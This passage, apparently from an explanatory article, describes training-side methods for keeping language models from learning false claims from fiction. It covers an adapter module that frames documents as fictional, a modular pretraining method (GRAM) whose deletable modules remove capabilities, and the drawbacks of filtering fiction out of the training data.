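Developers may also be able to change what the model learns from the text without changing the text itself. Penman applied the Goggles module only to the false documents and trained the model normally on the web text, which is how a developer would use it on a corpus with known fiction. The model kept treating the claims as fictional even under further training that pushed it back towards them. But the module failed to apply the fictional frame when the learning rate was lower than in the module's own training, and Penman has tried it only on adapters for an 8-billion-parameter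 model.

Anthropic describes a pretraining method, GRAM, that gives each specialised category of data its own small module in every feed-forward layer. The module is active when the model trains on that category, and deleting it removes the related capability. The published example is biology with dangerous uses. If the category were fiction, deleting the module might also remove the ability to discuss novels, which most developers would want to keep.

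Removing fiction from the training data has a cruder version of the same drawback. It would prevent a model from learning false claims from the novels that are filtered out. But labelled novels are easier to detect than satire that has lost its label, so a filter could remove the clearly marked fiction and leave the kinds a model is more likely to mistake for fact. It could also remove the reviews and plot summaries that identify the stories as invented.
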